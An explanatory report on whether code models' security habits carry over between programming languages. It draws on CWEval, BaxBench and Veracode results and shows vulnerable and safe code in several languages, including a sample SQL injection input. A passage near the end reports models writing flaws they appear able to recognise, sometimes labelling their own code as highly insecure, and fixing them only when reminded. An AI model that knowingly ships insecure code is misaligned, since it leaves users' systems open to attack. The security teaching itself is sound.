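# Do code models' security habits transfer across programming languages and ecosystems?

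## What would it mean for a security habit to carry over between languages?

A code model is a language model that people use to write or edit code. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run on code models, and much of the code they produce works as intended but leaves an opening for an attacker. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study in which about 40% of the programs from GitHub Copilot, another assistant, were vulnerable.

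These flaws are more common in some programming languages than in others. A model may handle a risk safely in Python but mishandle it in C. Python is a well-covered language, meaning that it has a lot of training data, many benchmarks and mature security tools. Most languages have less of all three, but people still use code models to write in them, so it matters whether secure coding learned in a well-covered language carries over to the rest.

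A model's security habit is what it does about a security risk when the request does not mention security. For example, the request "Write a function that looks up a user by email address" involves a security risk but does not mention it.

Two stages of training shape the habit. First, developers train the model to predict text across very large collections of prose and code, including plenty of insecure code. Then, in post-training, they show it worked examples, train it on people's preferences between answers, or reward it for code that passes tests. Developers can deliberately teach secure coding at this stage, and every code example they use has to be in a particular language.

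To compare languages, researchers need a common name for each kind of mistake. Nearly all of them use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains with a community of contributors. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that could, under some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a CVE identifier labels a publicly known vulnerability in a particular product, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* points out. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, which MITRE released in October 2026, has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

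### Noticing, remedy and call

Take SQL injection, which is number 89 in the catalogue. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. A program that builds its SQL by gluing a user's text into a command gives that user a chance to rewrite the command. Suppose the program means to run this:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = '<what the user typed>'
```

A user who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the query's quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user in the table. MITRE's *CWE-89*, which describes a similar attack, also reports that in 2008 attackers compromised a large number of web servers with one injection string. The same string worked unchanged against many different programs, so the attack, at least, carries over well.

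Avoiding the flaw takes three separate things, and a model can have some of them without the others.

The model has to treat the email address as untrusted, meaning that its code handles a value from a web form differently from a constant that the programmer typed. It has to have learned the general remedy, which for SQL injection is a parameterised query. This sends the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. The model also has to have learned the call that does this in the language it is writing.

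Noticing and remedy are the same in Python, Java and PHP. The calls are not. In Python, with the built-in sqlite3 database module, the unsafe and the safe version look like this:

```python
# unsafe
cur.execute(f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = '{email}'")
# safe
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

In Java:

```java
// unsafe
Statement st = conn.createStatement();
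st.executeQuery("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'");
// safe
PreparedStatement ps =
    conn.prepareStatement("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = ?");
ps.setString(1, email);
ps.executeQuery();
```

And in PHP, with its PDO database library:

```php
// unsafe
$pdo->query("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = '$email'");
// safe
$st = $pdo->prepare("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email = ?");
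$st->execute([$email]);
```

The question mark is a placeholder, and in all three languages the program sends the value separately from the command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, notes that almost every language has an interface for doing this. A model that had learned from Python to notice the problem and fix it would still have to learn a few details in Java, and these are easy to get wrong.

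In Python, a safe database query can differ from an unsafe one by only a few punctuation marks. *gh-95271*, a 2022 revision of Python's sqlite3 documentation, warns against filling in a query with string operations such as the percent sign, which pastes the value into the text before the query reaches the database. One real repair, in a dataset of vulnerable and fixed functions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, only replaces the percent sign with a comma and wraps the value in brackets. The database library then receives the query text and the value separately.

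In Java, the mistake can take a different form. Oracle's *Using Prepared Statements* explains that a prepared statement receives its SQL when it is created, and that the database always treats data supplied afterward as the content of a parameter. But if a programmer first joins the email address to the SQL text and then passes the result to `prepareStatement`, any attack in the address is already part of the command, and the safe call doesn't protect against it. The same thing can happen with `prepare` in PHP. A model that carried over the phrase "use prepared statements" without the reason for it could make this mistake.

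Placeholders work only for data. If a user can choose whether a list is sorted in ascending or descending order, the word `ASC` or `DESC` is part of the command, so a placeholder can't replace it. The PHP manual page *SQL Injection* handles that case by checking the word against a short list of permitted values, and OWASP recommends the same for table and column names. An older remedy, escaping, marks dangerous characters so that the database treats them as plain text. The PHP page keeps it as a fallback for database libraries that cannot bind values, but OWASP strongly discourages it. A model could therefore carry either a good or a weak form of the general remedy into a new language.

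MITRE's catalogue has a similar division. MITRE classes CWE-89 as a "base" weakness, a level it describes as mostly independent of any technology, and lists "Not Language-Specific" among the affected platforms. Below CWE-89 is a "variant", CWE-564, which covers SQL injection through Hibernate, a database library for Java. Noticing and remedy belong at the base level, while the call belongs further down, where the catalogue starts to name particular products.

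### Weaknesses that some languages barely have

SQL injection suits the question because it can happen in almost any language, unlike a buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory of fixed size, and a program that copies 24 characters into a buffer for 20 may write over whatever lies next to it. An attacker who controls the extra characters can sometimes take over the program. MITRE's *CWE-120*, the entry for the classic form of this mistake, lists C, C++ and assembly as the affected languages. Java and Perl manage their own memory and are not subject to it. Ada and C# usually protect against it, but a programmer can switch the protection off. MITRE also warns that a program in a safe language may call native code, such as a C library, and the overflow can happen there.

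A Java program with no buffer overflows is not evidence that a model has a good security habit, because Java itself prevents them. Training a model on Java would give it no occasion to learn the check that C requires, and training it on C could not improve a Java score that had no room to improve. Any average over "all weaknesses" has this problem, because the average for C includes mistakes that Java programmers can rarely make. Comparisons are more reliable when they are limited to weaknesses that can occur in both languages.

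### Equal scores and transfer

Security habits transfer when training or guidance in one language changes the security of the code a model writes in another. For example, training a model in Python might change how secure its PHP is. People often confuse transfer with a separate question, whether the model's code is equally secure in both languages.

Whether a model writes equally secure code in two languages and whether training in one improves its security in the other are separate questions. A model could score equally well in Python and PHP because its training data contained plenty of safe code in each, and it learned the two separately. More training in Python might then leave its PHP unchanged. Another model could be much worse in PHP and still improve there as much as in Python whenever it was trained in Python. Comparing finished models, even a large number of them, cannot distinguish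 these cases. Researchers have to measure security in both languages, train the model in only one, and measure both again.

The result of such an experiment fits in a single number, the transfer ratio:

**transfer ratio = gain in the untrained language ÷ gain in the trained language**

In each of these three invented cases, the training is in Python only, and the figures are the percentage of working programs that are also secure.

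| Invented case | Python, before and after | PHP, before and after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at the start, no transfer | 60 → 80 | 60 → 60 | 0 ÷ 20 = 0 |
| Unequal at the start, partial transfer | 60 → 80 | 40 → 50 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |
| Unequal at the start, full transfer | 60 → 80 | 30 → 50 | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 |

With full transfer, PHP remains 30 points behind. With partial transfer, both languages improve, but the gap between them widens from 20 points to 30. The gap widens whenever the trained language starts ahead and the ratio is below 1. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the training had made PHP worse, when PHP had gained 10 points.

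The ratio can also mislead. It can exceed 1, and it is negative if training in Python lowers the PHP score. It means little when the gain in the trained language is small. With 100 independent programs and a true rate of 60%, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points in either direction, so a ratio of 3 points to 2 is just noise. A high starting score also caps the ratio. If PHP starts at 95%, it can gain at most 5 points, so against a 20-point gain in Python the ratio cannot pass 0.25. It may then be fairer to compare the share of failures that training removed. In every case above, Python's failures fall from 40% to 20%. If PHP's fell from 5% to 2.5%, training would have removed half the failures in both languages, but the transfer ratio would be only 0.125.

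Any further training on code might shift a model's behaviour in PHP, even if the code had nothing to do with security. To isolate the effect of the security training, a careful experiment trains a second copy of the model on a similar amount of ordinary Python and subtracts the change in that copy from the change in the first.

### How CWEval scores a program

All this requires a way to decide whether a program is secure. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is one benchmark that tests the same programs for both function and security. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in five languages, with 25 tasks in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go, plus 11 more in C for memory errors alone. It does not cover Java or PHP, two of the three languages in the SQL example.

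In each task the model receives part of a source file, containing the imports the solution may use, the first line of a function, and a comment describing what the function should do. The model writes the rest. The task involves a security risk that the comment does not mention. Another set of prompts does ask for secure code, but Santos de Moura and colleagues left it out because they wanted to see what developers get by default.

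A functional test then checks that the program does its job, and an exploit test runs it on an attack input to check whether the attack works. For log injection (CWE-117), where a line break inside a message lets an attacker forge an entry in a program's log, a suitable input is a message with a line break followed by a fake entry. The program fails the exploit test only if it misbehaves on that input. A static analyser, by contrast, reads code without running it and looks for suspicious patterns.

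The benchmark's makers also wrote two working reference solutions for each task, one insecure and one secure. These confirm that working code for the task can be insecure but doesn't have to be.

Running both the functional and security tests on the same program keeps useless code from counting as a success. A function that does nothing is immune to most attacks, so if researchers measured only security, a model could get a perfect score by writing such functions, and a model that was weak in an obscure language might look safe there.

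The exploit test cannot show which part of the habit failed. A program may be vulnerable because the model did not recognize the risk, or because it chose the right remedy but used the wrong function call. Running both sets of prompts would help to separate these cases. If a plain instruction to write secure code removes the flaw, the model could already produce the remedy and the correct call but had failed to recognize the risk. The imports complicate this comparison a little, since they may already point the model towards a particular library.

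### Three rates and a gap

Suppose a model writes 100 programs in some language. Eighty pass the functional test, and 60 of those also pass the exploit test. Researchers could report this result in several ways.

- The **func-sec rate** is the share of all programs that pass both tests: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- The **secure ratio** is the share of working programs that are also secure: 60 out of 80, or 75%.
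- The **conditional vulnerability rate** is the share of working programs that fail the exploit test: 20 out of 80, or 25%. It is always one minus the secure ratio.

The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work minus the share that work and are secure. Here that is 80% minus 60%, or 20 percentage points. Santos de Moura and colleagues take the gap and the conditional vulnerability rate from earlier work by Cannavale and colleagues. Throughout, "working" means only that the program passed the tests, which can miss errors.

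The choice of rate can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose the 100 programs above are in Python, and the same model also writes 100 programs in a less familiar language, of which 50 work and 40 are also secure (these numbers are also invented). Python is well ahead by the func-sec rate, 60% to 40%, but slightly behind by the secure ratio, 75% to 80%, and its gap is twice as wide, 20 points to 10. The func-sec rate is useful to a developer who wants to know how often a request yields usable, safe code, and the secure ratio to one deciding whether to trust a program that already works. The secure ratio is closer to a measure of habit, but it is still imperfect because it counts only programs that passed the functional test. In a language where the model's programs often fail that test, the ones that pass may come mostly from the easier tasks.

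Researchers also vary the number of attempts. Santos de Moura and colleagues had each model try every task 100 times and then estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would be both working and secure. With *n* attempts in all, of which *b* succeeded, the estimate for one task is

**1 − C(n − b, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* items out of *n*. When *k* is 1 this reduces to *b* ÷ *n*, the ordinary func-sec rate. Now suppose that only 2 of the 100 attempts succeed. At one attempt the score is 2%. At 50 attempts it is about 75%, because a random half of the programs will usually include at least one of the two good ones. The score for one attempt is the better guide to habit, being closer to what a developer gets on asking once. The score for 50 tells us whether the model can produce the safe version at all, and a model that could do so in PHP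 one time in fifty would have the call somewhere in its repertoire and seldom use it.

The choice of rate may decide whether an experiment finds transfer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after training in Python the number of working Python programs stays at 80 out of 100, while the number that are also secure rises from 48 to 64. In PHP, the number of working programs rises from 50 to 66 out of 100, and the number that are also secure rises from 25 to 33. The func-sec rate gains 16 points in Python and 8 in PHP, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.5. But the secure ratio rises from 60% to 80% in Python and stays at 50% in PHP, which gives a transfer ratio of zero. The model produces more working PHP programs after the training, but half of them still fail the exploit test.

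## How much does the security of generated code differ between languages?

C was the worst language for 27 of the 32 models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested on CWEval. The models came from two proprietary families (OpenAI and Google) and five open-weight ones (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). From each family, the researchers tested three successive releases of the flagship model, plus a smaller, cheaper model where one existed. Each model attempted all 119 tasks 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs.

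In every model family, the newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest one did, but no family closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure. With a single attempt, the newest models' gaps ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked, so roughly three in ten of the working ones failed the exploit test. Google's code had become much more secure since Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the share of programs that worked had risen by about as much, so the gap barely changed.

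### Where C falls behind

Those figures combine five languages. Santos de Moura and colleagues also computed the conditional vulnerability rate for each language. C had the highest average rate, Go and C++ came next, and JavaScript and Python had the lowest.

Although C programmers manage memory by hand, memory errors don't explain why C came last. The researchers left CWEval's 11 tasks on memory errors out of C's score, and every model had a lower vulnerability rate on those tasks than in any of the five languages. C also came last when the researchers counted only the 15 weaknesses that CWEval tests in all five languages, so its ranking isn't due to being tested on a harder set of weaknesses.

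The evidence is thinner than the count of 380,800 programs makes it seem. Without the memory tasks, C has only 20 tasks, and all 32 models attempted the same 20. One awkward task would therefore worsen every model's result, so a pattern found in 27 of the 32 models is not 27 independent findings. If each task produced the same number of working programs, a single task would account for 5 points of C's rate. Santos de Moura and colleagues warn that several weaknesses rest on one or two tasks. They tested whether the gap changed significantly between releases, but report no such test for the differences between languages.

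In four of the seven model families (Google, Qwen, Z.ai and MiniMax), the security of generated C code has fallen further behind that of the other four languages. C improved the least of the five between each family's oldest and newest releases. In OpenAI's models, by contrast, C improved the most, and the newest models have the smallest differences between languages of any family's newest release.

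Two weaknesses account for most of C's slow progress. Path traversal (CWE-22) lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, usually by putting `../` in a file name. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) lets an attacker's text run as code in another user's web browser. Google's smaller models have almost eliminated cross-site scripting from their Go and Python code, but every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for the tasks that test for it was still vulnerable.

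OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, does comparatively well on both cross-site scripting and path traversal. Its cross-site scripting rate is zero across all languages, so it must be zero in C as well. Among the newest models, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro fail less than half the time on path traversal, and DeepSeek is not among the four families whose C code fell further behind other languages. MiniMax reduced cross-site scripting almost as much as OpenAI did but made no such progress on path traversal, and its C code did fall further behind. Moonshot did badly on both weaknesses, yet its C code did not fall further behind, perhaps because its code in other languages improved little.

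So OpenAI's models seem to differ because OpenAI fixed the particular flaws that had kept generated C from becoming more secure. It may have trained the models on more secure C, or something they learned in another language may have carried over.

### A study that found little difference

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion with the same benchmark. They tested four releases each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with 10 attempts per task, producing 14,280 programs. For the latest releases, their main measure, the gap after ten attempts, was about 10 points for GPT, 18 for Claude and 25 for Llama.

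Cannavale and colleagues broke the scores down by language only to check whether one especially vulnerable language, such as C, was producing the whole gap between security and function. They found slight differences between languages. Llama 4 had a narrower gap in C than in Python, and GPT-5.2 did best in C++. But security lagged behind function in all five languages across successive releases, and they concluded that language was "not a primary discriminator of the observed trends".

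The last word matters because they were asking whether the languages move together over time, which languages can do while still being far apart. Santos de Moura and colleagues agree that each family's gap develops in a similar way across languages, but they disagree about what happens to individual weaknesses, which a single score per language can hide completely. In this invented example, the figures are conditional vulnerability rates in percent, and both weaknesses count equally.

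| | Python, oldest → newest | Go, oldest → newest |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness A | 10 → 0 | 80 → 60 |
| Weakness B | 80 → 60 | 10 → 0 |
| Average | 45 → 30 | 45 → 30 |

Although the averages are identical across languages at both dates, a developer whose program is exposed to weakness A has much more reason to worry in Go than in Python.

Real differences between languages are just as large. CWE-347 covers programs that fail to check a digital signature properly. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs for this weakness were vulnerable, as were 71% of the C programs but only 4% of the Python ones. On CWE-502, where a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have written, 80% of working Python programs were vulnerable and none of the JavaScript ones. JavaScript did worse than Python on CWE-95, where a program runs a user's input as code. Vulnerability rates were close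 to the maximum in every language for log injection and for HTTP response splitting, a related flaw in which line breaks let an attacker forge parts of a web server's reply.

Kharma and colleagues likewise found a different mix of flaws in each language, according to a summary by Santos de Moura and colleagues. Memory errors were most frequent in C and C++, and mistakes with cryptography and XML, a data format, were most frequent in Java and Python.

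Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because C also came last on average. The number of attempts probably matters too. Suppose every program written for a task works, but only 20% of the C programs are secure, compared with 80% of the Python ones. On a single attempt, the two languages are 60 points apart. With ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one secure program is 89% in C and nearly 100% in Python, a difference of only 11 points. A developer who asks once will therefore see a much larger difference between languages than a measure based on ten attempts shows.

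The gap also looks narrow when little of the code works, so Llama 4's narrow gap in C may not reflect a real strength.

Cannavale and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely failed on out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), where a program reads past the end of a block of memory, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed every time. They attribute this to the newer models' more ambitious handling of memory in C and C++. A model that got worse in this way while improving on path traversal would have become less secure in those languages, though its average could still have risen.

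### The same application in 14 frameworks

CWEval has separate tasks for each language, so differences between languages may partly reflect differences between tasks. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having models build each application with several different tools.

The applications are backends, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests. The 28 applications include a message board, a calculator and a store for credit card numbers. A model has to build each one in 14 frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. A framework is a library that supplies the basic structure of a backend. Four of the frameworks are for Python, four for JavaScript, three for Go, and one each for PHP, Ruby and Rust.

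Each application comes with a specification of the requests it must accept and the replies it must give. The tests only send requests and check the replies, so the same tests work for an application in any language. Most of the attacks work this way too. For the calculator, a user sends a sum as text and the application returns the answer. A lazy solution passes the text to the language's own command for running code, which will calculate 2 + 2 but will also run any code an attacker sends. The attack sends some code and checks whether the server ran it. Other attacks examine the data the application stored, for example by trying to recover passwords from its database.

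Security experts wrote the attacks and refined them using solutions by both people and models. The attacks cover 13 types of weakness, with an average of 3.3 per application. They don't depend on the language, so a flaw counts equally in Rust and Python. This is an advantage over scanners that work better on some languages than others.

Vero and colleagues tested 11 models that were current in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working applications, at 60%, but only about 29% of its applications were both working and secure (the func-sec rate). OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest func-sec rate, at 35%. For a typical model, around half of the working applications were open to attack.

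The framework made a large difference. Models did better with frameworks in popular languages such as Python and JavaScript than with Actix (Rust) and Lumen (PHP), where fewer applications worked and a larger share of the working ones was vulnerable. If the working applications were mostly the easier and safer ones, the models' real disadvantage in Rust and PHP is greater than the secure ratio shows.

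The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the samples are small. Models that do not reason before answering had ten attempts per task, but the reasoning models, including o1, had only one because they were expensive to run. For o1, this means 28 applications per framework with each version of the prompt. If ten of those worked, a single application would shift the secure ratio by 10 points.

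The benchmark also can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of its framework. PHP appears only through Lumen, which is much less popular than most of the other frameworks, with 7,600 GitHub stars against 82,100 for Python's Django. Lumen also requires the model to spread its code over several files, and o1 had more trouble with multi-file frameworks. PHP might have done better with another framework. The evidence that Rust itself is difficult is stronger, because its framework, Actix, needs only one file, but Actix is also the only Rust framework in the benchmark.

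o1's results still varied by framework when Vero and colleagues asked it for secure code. This happened both with a general reminder to follow good security practice and with a list of the application's likely vulnerabilities and ways to avoid them. Because the list had already identified the vulnerabilities, at least part of the trouble in the weaker frameworks must lie in implementing the fixes.

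Secure solutions also need more extra code in some frameworks than in others. Across all models and tasks, they were 5.9% longer than vulnerable ones. The difference was around 10% with Gin (Go) and Express (JavaScript), but 0.9% with aiohttp (Python). JavaScript and Python are both popular languages, so popularity does not determine how much extra code a secure solution needs.

Newer models write working code more often than earlier ones. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov that tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. Their code worked 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But it both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke only 24% to 36% of the time. Checkmarx, which sells application security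 products, paid for the study and said that it had no part in designing the tests or drawing the conclusions.

If the same has happened with less popular frameworks, most generated applications in Rust and PHP now work, so broken code adds less to the difference between languages than it did, though the contribution from vulnerable code may not have shrunk.

### Java, according to Veracode

Neither CWEval nor BaxBench includes Java, which does far worse than the other languages in a series of tests by Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Veracode gives models ordinary programming requests in Java, C#, JavaScript and Python, without mentioning security. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of language and one of four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography. Veracode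 then uses its own static analyser to judge whether the code is secure.

In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported pass rates of 63% for Python and 30% for Java. By October, Java had reached 31% and the other three languages were between 57% and 64%, according to Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026). Java therefore trailed every other language in the test by at least 26 points.

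Every language is tested on the same four weaknesses in equal numbers, so a harder mix of tasks doesn't explain Java's overall pass rate of 31%. On average across languages, models pass only 18% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and 13% of those on log injection, but 84% on SQL injection and 87% on weak cryptography. Even if models failed every Java task on the first two weaknesses, a 31% overall rate would mean they passed only about 62% of the Java tasks on the other two. If they passed any of the first two, their rate on the others was lower still. Part of Java's low pass rate therefore seems to come from SQL injection and cryptography flaws that models mostly avoid in other languages.

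Newer models are slowly getting better at writing secure Java. In its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), Veracode described them as noticeably better at secure C# and Java, and speculated that AI companies were tuning their models for the languages large businesses use. By July 2026, Java was the only language with a clear upward trend, but it still ranked last for security.

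The exact percentages warrant caution. Veracode has a commercial interest in the results, and its July release recommends its own products. A static analyser can miss flaws or report false ones, and may do so more in one language than another. A program can also pass Veracode's security check without doing its job. Veracode reports that nearly all the code compiles, but that is a much weaker requirement than passing functional tests, so its figures are not directly comparable with either the func-sec rate or the secure ratio.

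Veracode's averages are also inconsistent. Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62% in October, and Vonk confirmed that the 18 models' scores average 62.1%. But the four languages average 52.9% and the four weaknesses 50.4%. With five tasks for each combination of language and weakness, all three averages should be the same. July's figures have a similar discrepancy, with a headline figure of 56% but an average of 49% across the four weaknesses. Veracode may have weighted the tasks or chosen the models differently for each breakdown, but it does not explain the difference in its October announcement. A discrepancy of about 10 points makes small changes hard to interpret, but it is too small to account for the gap between Java and the other languages.

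A new version of a model can improve security in one language without improving it in others. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in tests from August 2026. The overall pass rate rose from 68% to 70%. In Python it rose from 70% to 85%, while JavaScript stayed the same and C# and Java did not share the gain. With 20 tasks per language, the Python gain amounts to three tasks, which is weak evidence. If the four languages count equally, that gain alone would have raised the overall rate by nearly 4 points rather than 2, so the combined pass rate for C# and Java probably fell.

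GPT-5.6 Sol also helped give OpenAI the smallest differences between languages on CWEval. The two tests share only Python and JavaScript and mostly test for different weaknesses, so the model's code can be fairly similar in security across C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python but much less secure in Java.

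## Why is the same weakness avoided in one language and written in another?

To find out why the same weakness is common in one language and rare in another, Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples of secure and insecure programs from the oldest and newest flagship of each model family. They concluded that models take the shortest route for the given language and prompt, even if it is unsafe. If so, part of what looks like a model's security habit comes from the software library it uses. Changing the library's default behaviour, or showing the model a safe function, should then change how secure the code is.

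### Libraries that make the choice

Among the weaknesses that CWEval tests in all five languages, signature checking (CWE-347) is where the languages differ most. After a user logs in, many web applications give the browser a signed token and check the signature on every later request. The token names the algorithm that produced its signature, but a careful program accepts only the algorithm it expects. The relevant calls look roughly like this:

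```python
# Python: the library demands the last argument
claims = jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

```go
// Go: accepts any algorithm in the HMAC family
parsed, err := jwt.Parse(token, func(t *jwt.Token) (any, error) {
    return key, nil
})
```

HMAC is a family of methods that sign with a shared secret key, and HS256 is one of them. The insecure programs in Go, C and JavaScript checked the signature with the right key but accepted any HMAC algorithm. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it will decode a token, so almost every Python program names one. Go programmers can add the same restriction, but they have to remember to. The Python library's requirement probably explains most of the difference in conditional vulnerability rates, which were 4% in Python and 73% in Go.

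Models that almost always specify the algorithm in Python usually don't in Go. One possible explanation is that the Python program fails without `algorithms=["HS256"]`, so a model can learn to write it without learning that the restriction is there for security. The flaw is also less serious than the percentages make it look, since an attacker would still need the secret key to forge a token with any HMAC algorithm.

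The library is only part of the explanation, because every model faced the same tasks and libraries, yet some improved more than others. Google's and OpenAI's models got better at signature checks over successive releases, and their smaller models improved the most. No open-weight family made a comparable gain.

With unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), Python is the vulnerable language. The tasks involve YAML, a text format that programs often use for settings. As Symbiotic Security's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* explains, the PyYAML library can run code hidden in a YAML file if the programmer calls `yaml.load` with an unsafe loader. The safe alternative is `yaml.safe_load`. CWEval's Python prompt already imports an unsafe loader, and the programs mostly use it:

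```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)   # most programs: always vulnerable
yaml.safe_load(text)             # about one in five: always secure
```

In JavaScript, the YAML loader is safe by default, and none of the working programs was vulnerable. A model could call the loader with its default settings in both languages, without accounting for the risk in either, and its code would be secure only in JavaScript.

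The JavaScript result may be based on few working programs, at least for some models. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that almost all the working programs the newest DeepSeek models wrote for this weakness were vulnerable. No working JavaScript program was vulnerable, so hardly any of these models' JavaScript programs can have worked.

A model can also ignore the unsafe import. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the oldest of Google's smaller models, wrote no vulnerable programs for this weakness, but each of its successors wrote at least one.

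Libraries also produce differences within a single language. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) tested two models on tasks that use Java's security libraries. Llama 3.3 70B misused a library in 58.5% of its valid programs, and GPT-5.5 did so in more than a third. Llama's misuse rate reached 100% in six kinds of task, including symmetric encryption, key derivation and certificate validation. Failures were most common where the programmer had to handle secrets, choose parameters or make several checks.

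Java's encryption library has a well-known insecure default. A programmer who writes `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` without naming a mode usually gets ECB, which encrypts identical blocks identically and so reveals patterns in the data. Defaults like this may partly explain Java's poor results in Veracode's tests.

### When the safe version takes more code

In C, the programs vulnerable to cross-site scripting (CWE-79) add the user's text directly to the page:

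```c
strcat(message, username);
```

A safe program first escapes the text, so the browser displays it instead of running it. Python and Go need only one library call for this. In C, the model has to write the escaping function itself, and it escapes text least often in that language.

JavaScript has a similar disadvantage when a program has to evaluate arithmetic typed by a user (CWE-95). The quickest solution is `eval(expression)`, which runs the text as code. Python programs usually parse the expression into a syntax tree first, for example with `ast.parse(expression, mode="eval")`, so they can reject anything except arithmetic. JavaScript's standard library has no such parser, and most of the JavaScript programs used `eval` or a similar function. The safe approach generally takes more code. Vero and colleagues found that secure solutions to BaxBench's calculator task were 15.1% longer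 than vulnerable ones, compared with an average of 5.9% across the benchmark.

But Python has `eval` too, and calling it takes much less code than building a syntax tree. In this case the models usually didn't choose the shortest solution.

Nor did they when unpacking archives in Go. Here path traversal (CWE-22) comes from a file in the archive with a name such as `../../config`. The C and C++ prompts contain an example of how to extract files, without a check on where they go, and the models copied it. In Python, the models called `extractall`, which unpacks everything at once, and left out the filter that would reject such names. In Go they had neither an example to copy nor a single call to use. Most of their programs included a check of their own, along these lines:

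```go
target := filepath.Join(dest, header.Name)
if !strings.HasPrefix(target, filepath.Clean(dest)+"/") {
    return errors.New("file outside destination")
}
```

This is hard to reconcile with cross-site scripting in C. The model had no ready-made safe function in either case, but it usually wrote the protection in Go and usually didn't in C. Models may have learned this check as part of unpacking an archive because Go programmers write it so often. They would then be writing the most familiar code, which is often also the shortest because programmers like short code too. Similarly, C++ had the lowest rate of XPath injection (CWE-643), the equivalent of SQL injection for XML documents, because most of the C++ programs avoided building the query from the user's text.

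Familiarity would also explain why models use outdated methods. Kharma, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*, gave five models the same 200 tasks in Python, Java, C++ and C. Many of the models did not use newer security features, such as those in Java 17, and outdated methods were especially common in C++. The study tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may be more up to date.

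Some newer models write less secure code than earlier ones because they make it more elaborate than necessary. In one CWEval task, a program has to search a text for a term that the user supplies. Earlier models wrote a plain text search, which takes no more code than the newer approach. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the term as a regular expression, a pattern that can take extremely long to match against certain texts. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can use this to stall the program (CWE-400).

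None of these studies counted how often each version of the code appears in the training data, so familiarity is still only a guess.

### Two flaws in every language

Log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), the two flaws that are common in all five CWEval languages, both come from leaving line breaks in a user's text. The Python programs typically build a log entry like this:

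```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

For response splitting, the programs check the header's type and then use its value without removing any line breaks. No language's library removed them either. But CWEval tests each function on its own, so it would not count a check that a web framework makes later, when it sends the header.

The fix takes only one extra step. GPT-5 took that step in more than half of its working programs for response splitting, but OpenAI's next flagship model did so less often. Security fixes are typically small. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites a large collection of security patches, most of them only one or two lines long.

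Models often write flaws that they seem able to identify. *Security of LLM-generated Code* describes cases in which a model added comments such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" to its own code. Vero and colleagues found that a security reminder made the mostly insecure solutions for two BaxBench applications, Logger and Forum, almost entirely secure. The models could already write the fix for those tasks, including the right function call, but usually didn't without the reminder.

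Log injection and response splitting would suit an experiment on transfer because models have plenty of room to improve in every language, the fix is the same in each, and no library default hides what the model does.

### Changing the code around the task

The explanations so far come from reading programs after they were written, and many rest on very few tasks. Peng and colleagues wrote 19 Go tasks, with at least one for each of the 15 weaknesses that all five languages share, so at least 11 of those weaknesses have only one Go task. Go's rate for signature checks may come from thousands of attempts at one function. Santos de Moura and colleagues treat their results for individual weaknesses as observations about the benchmark's tasks and don't claim that they hold for the weaknesses in general.

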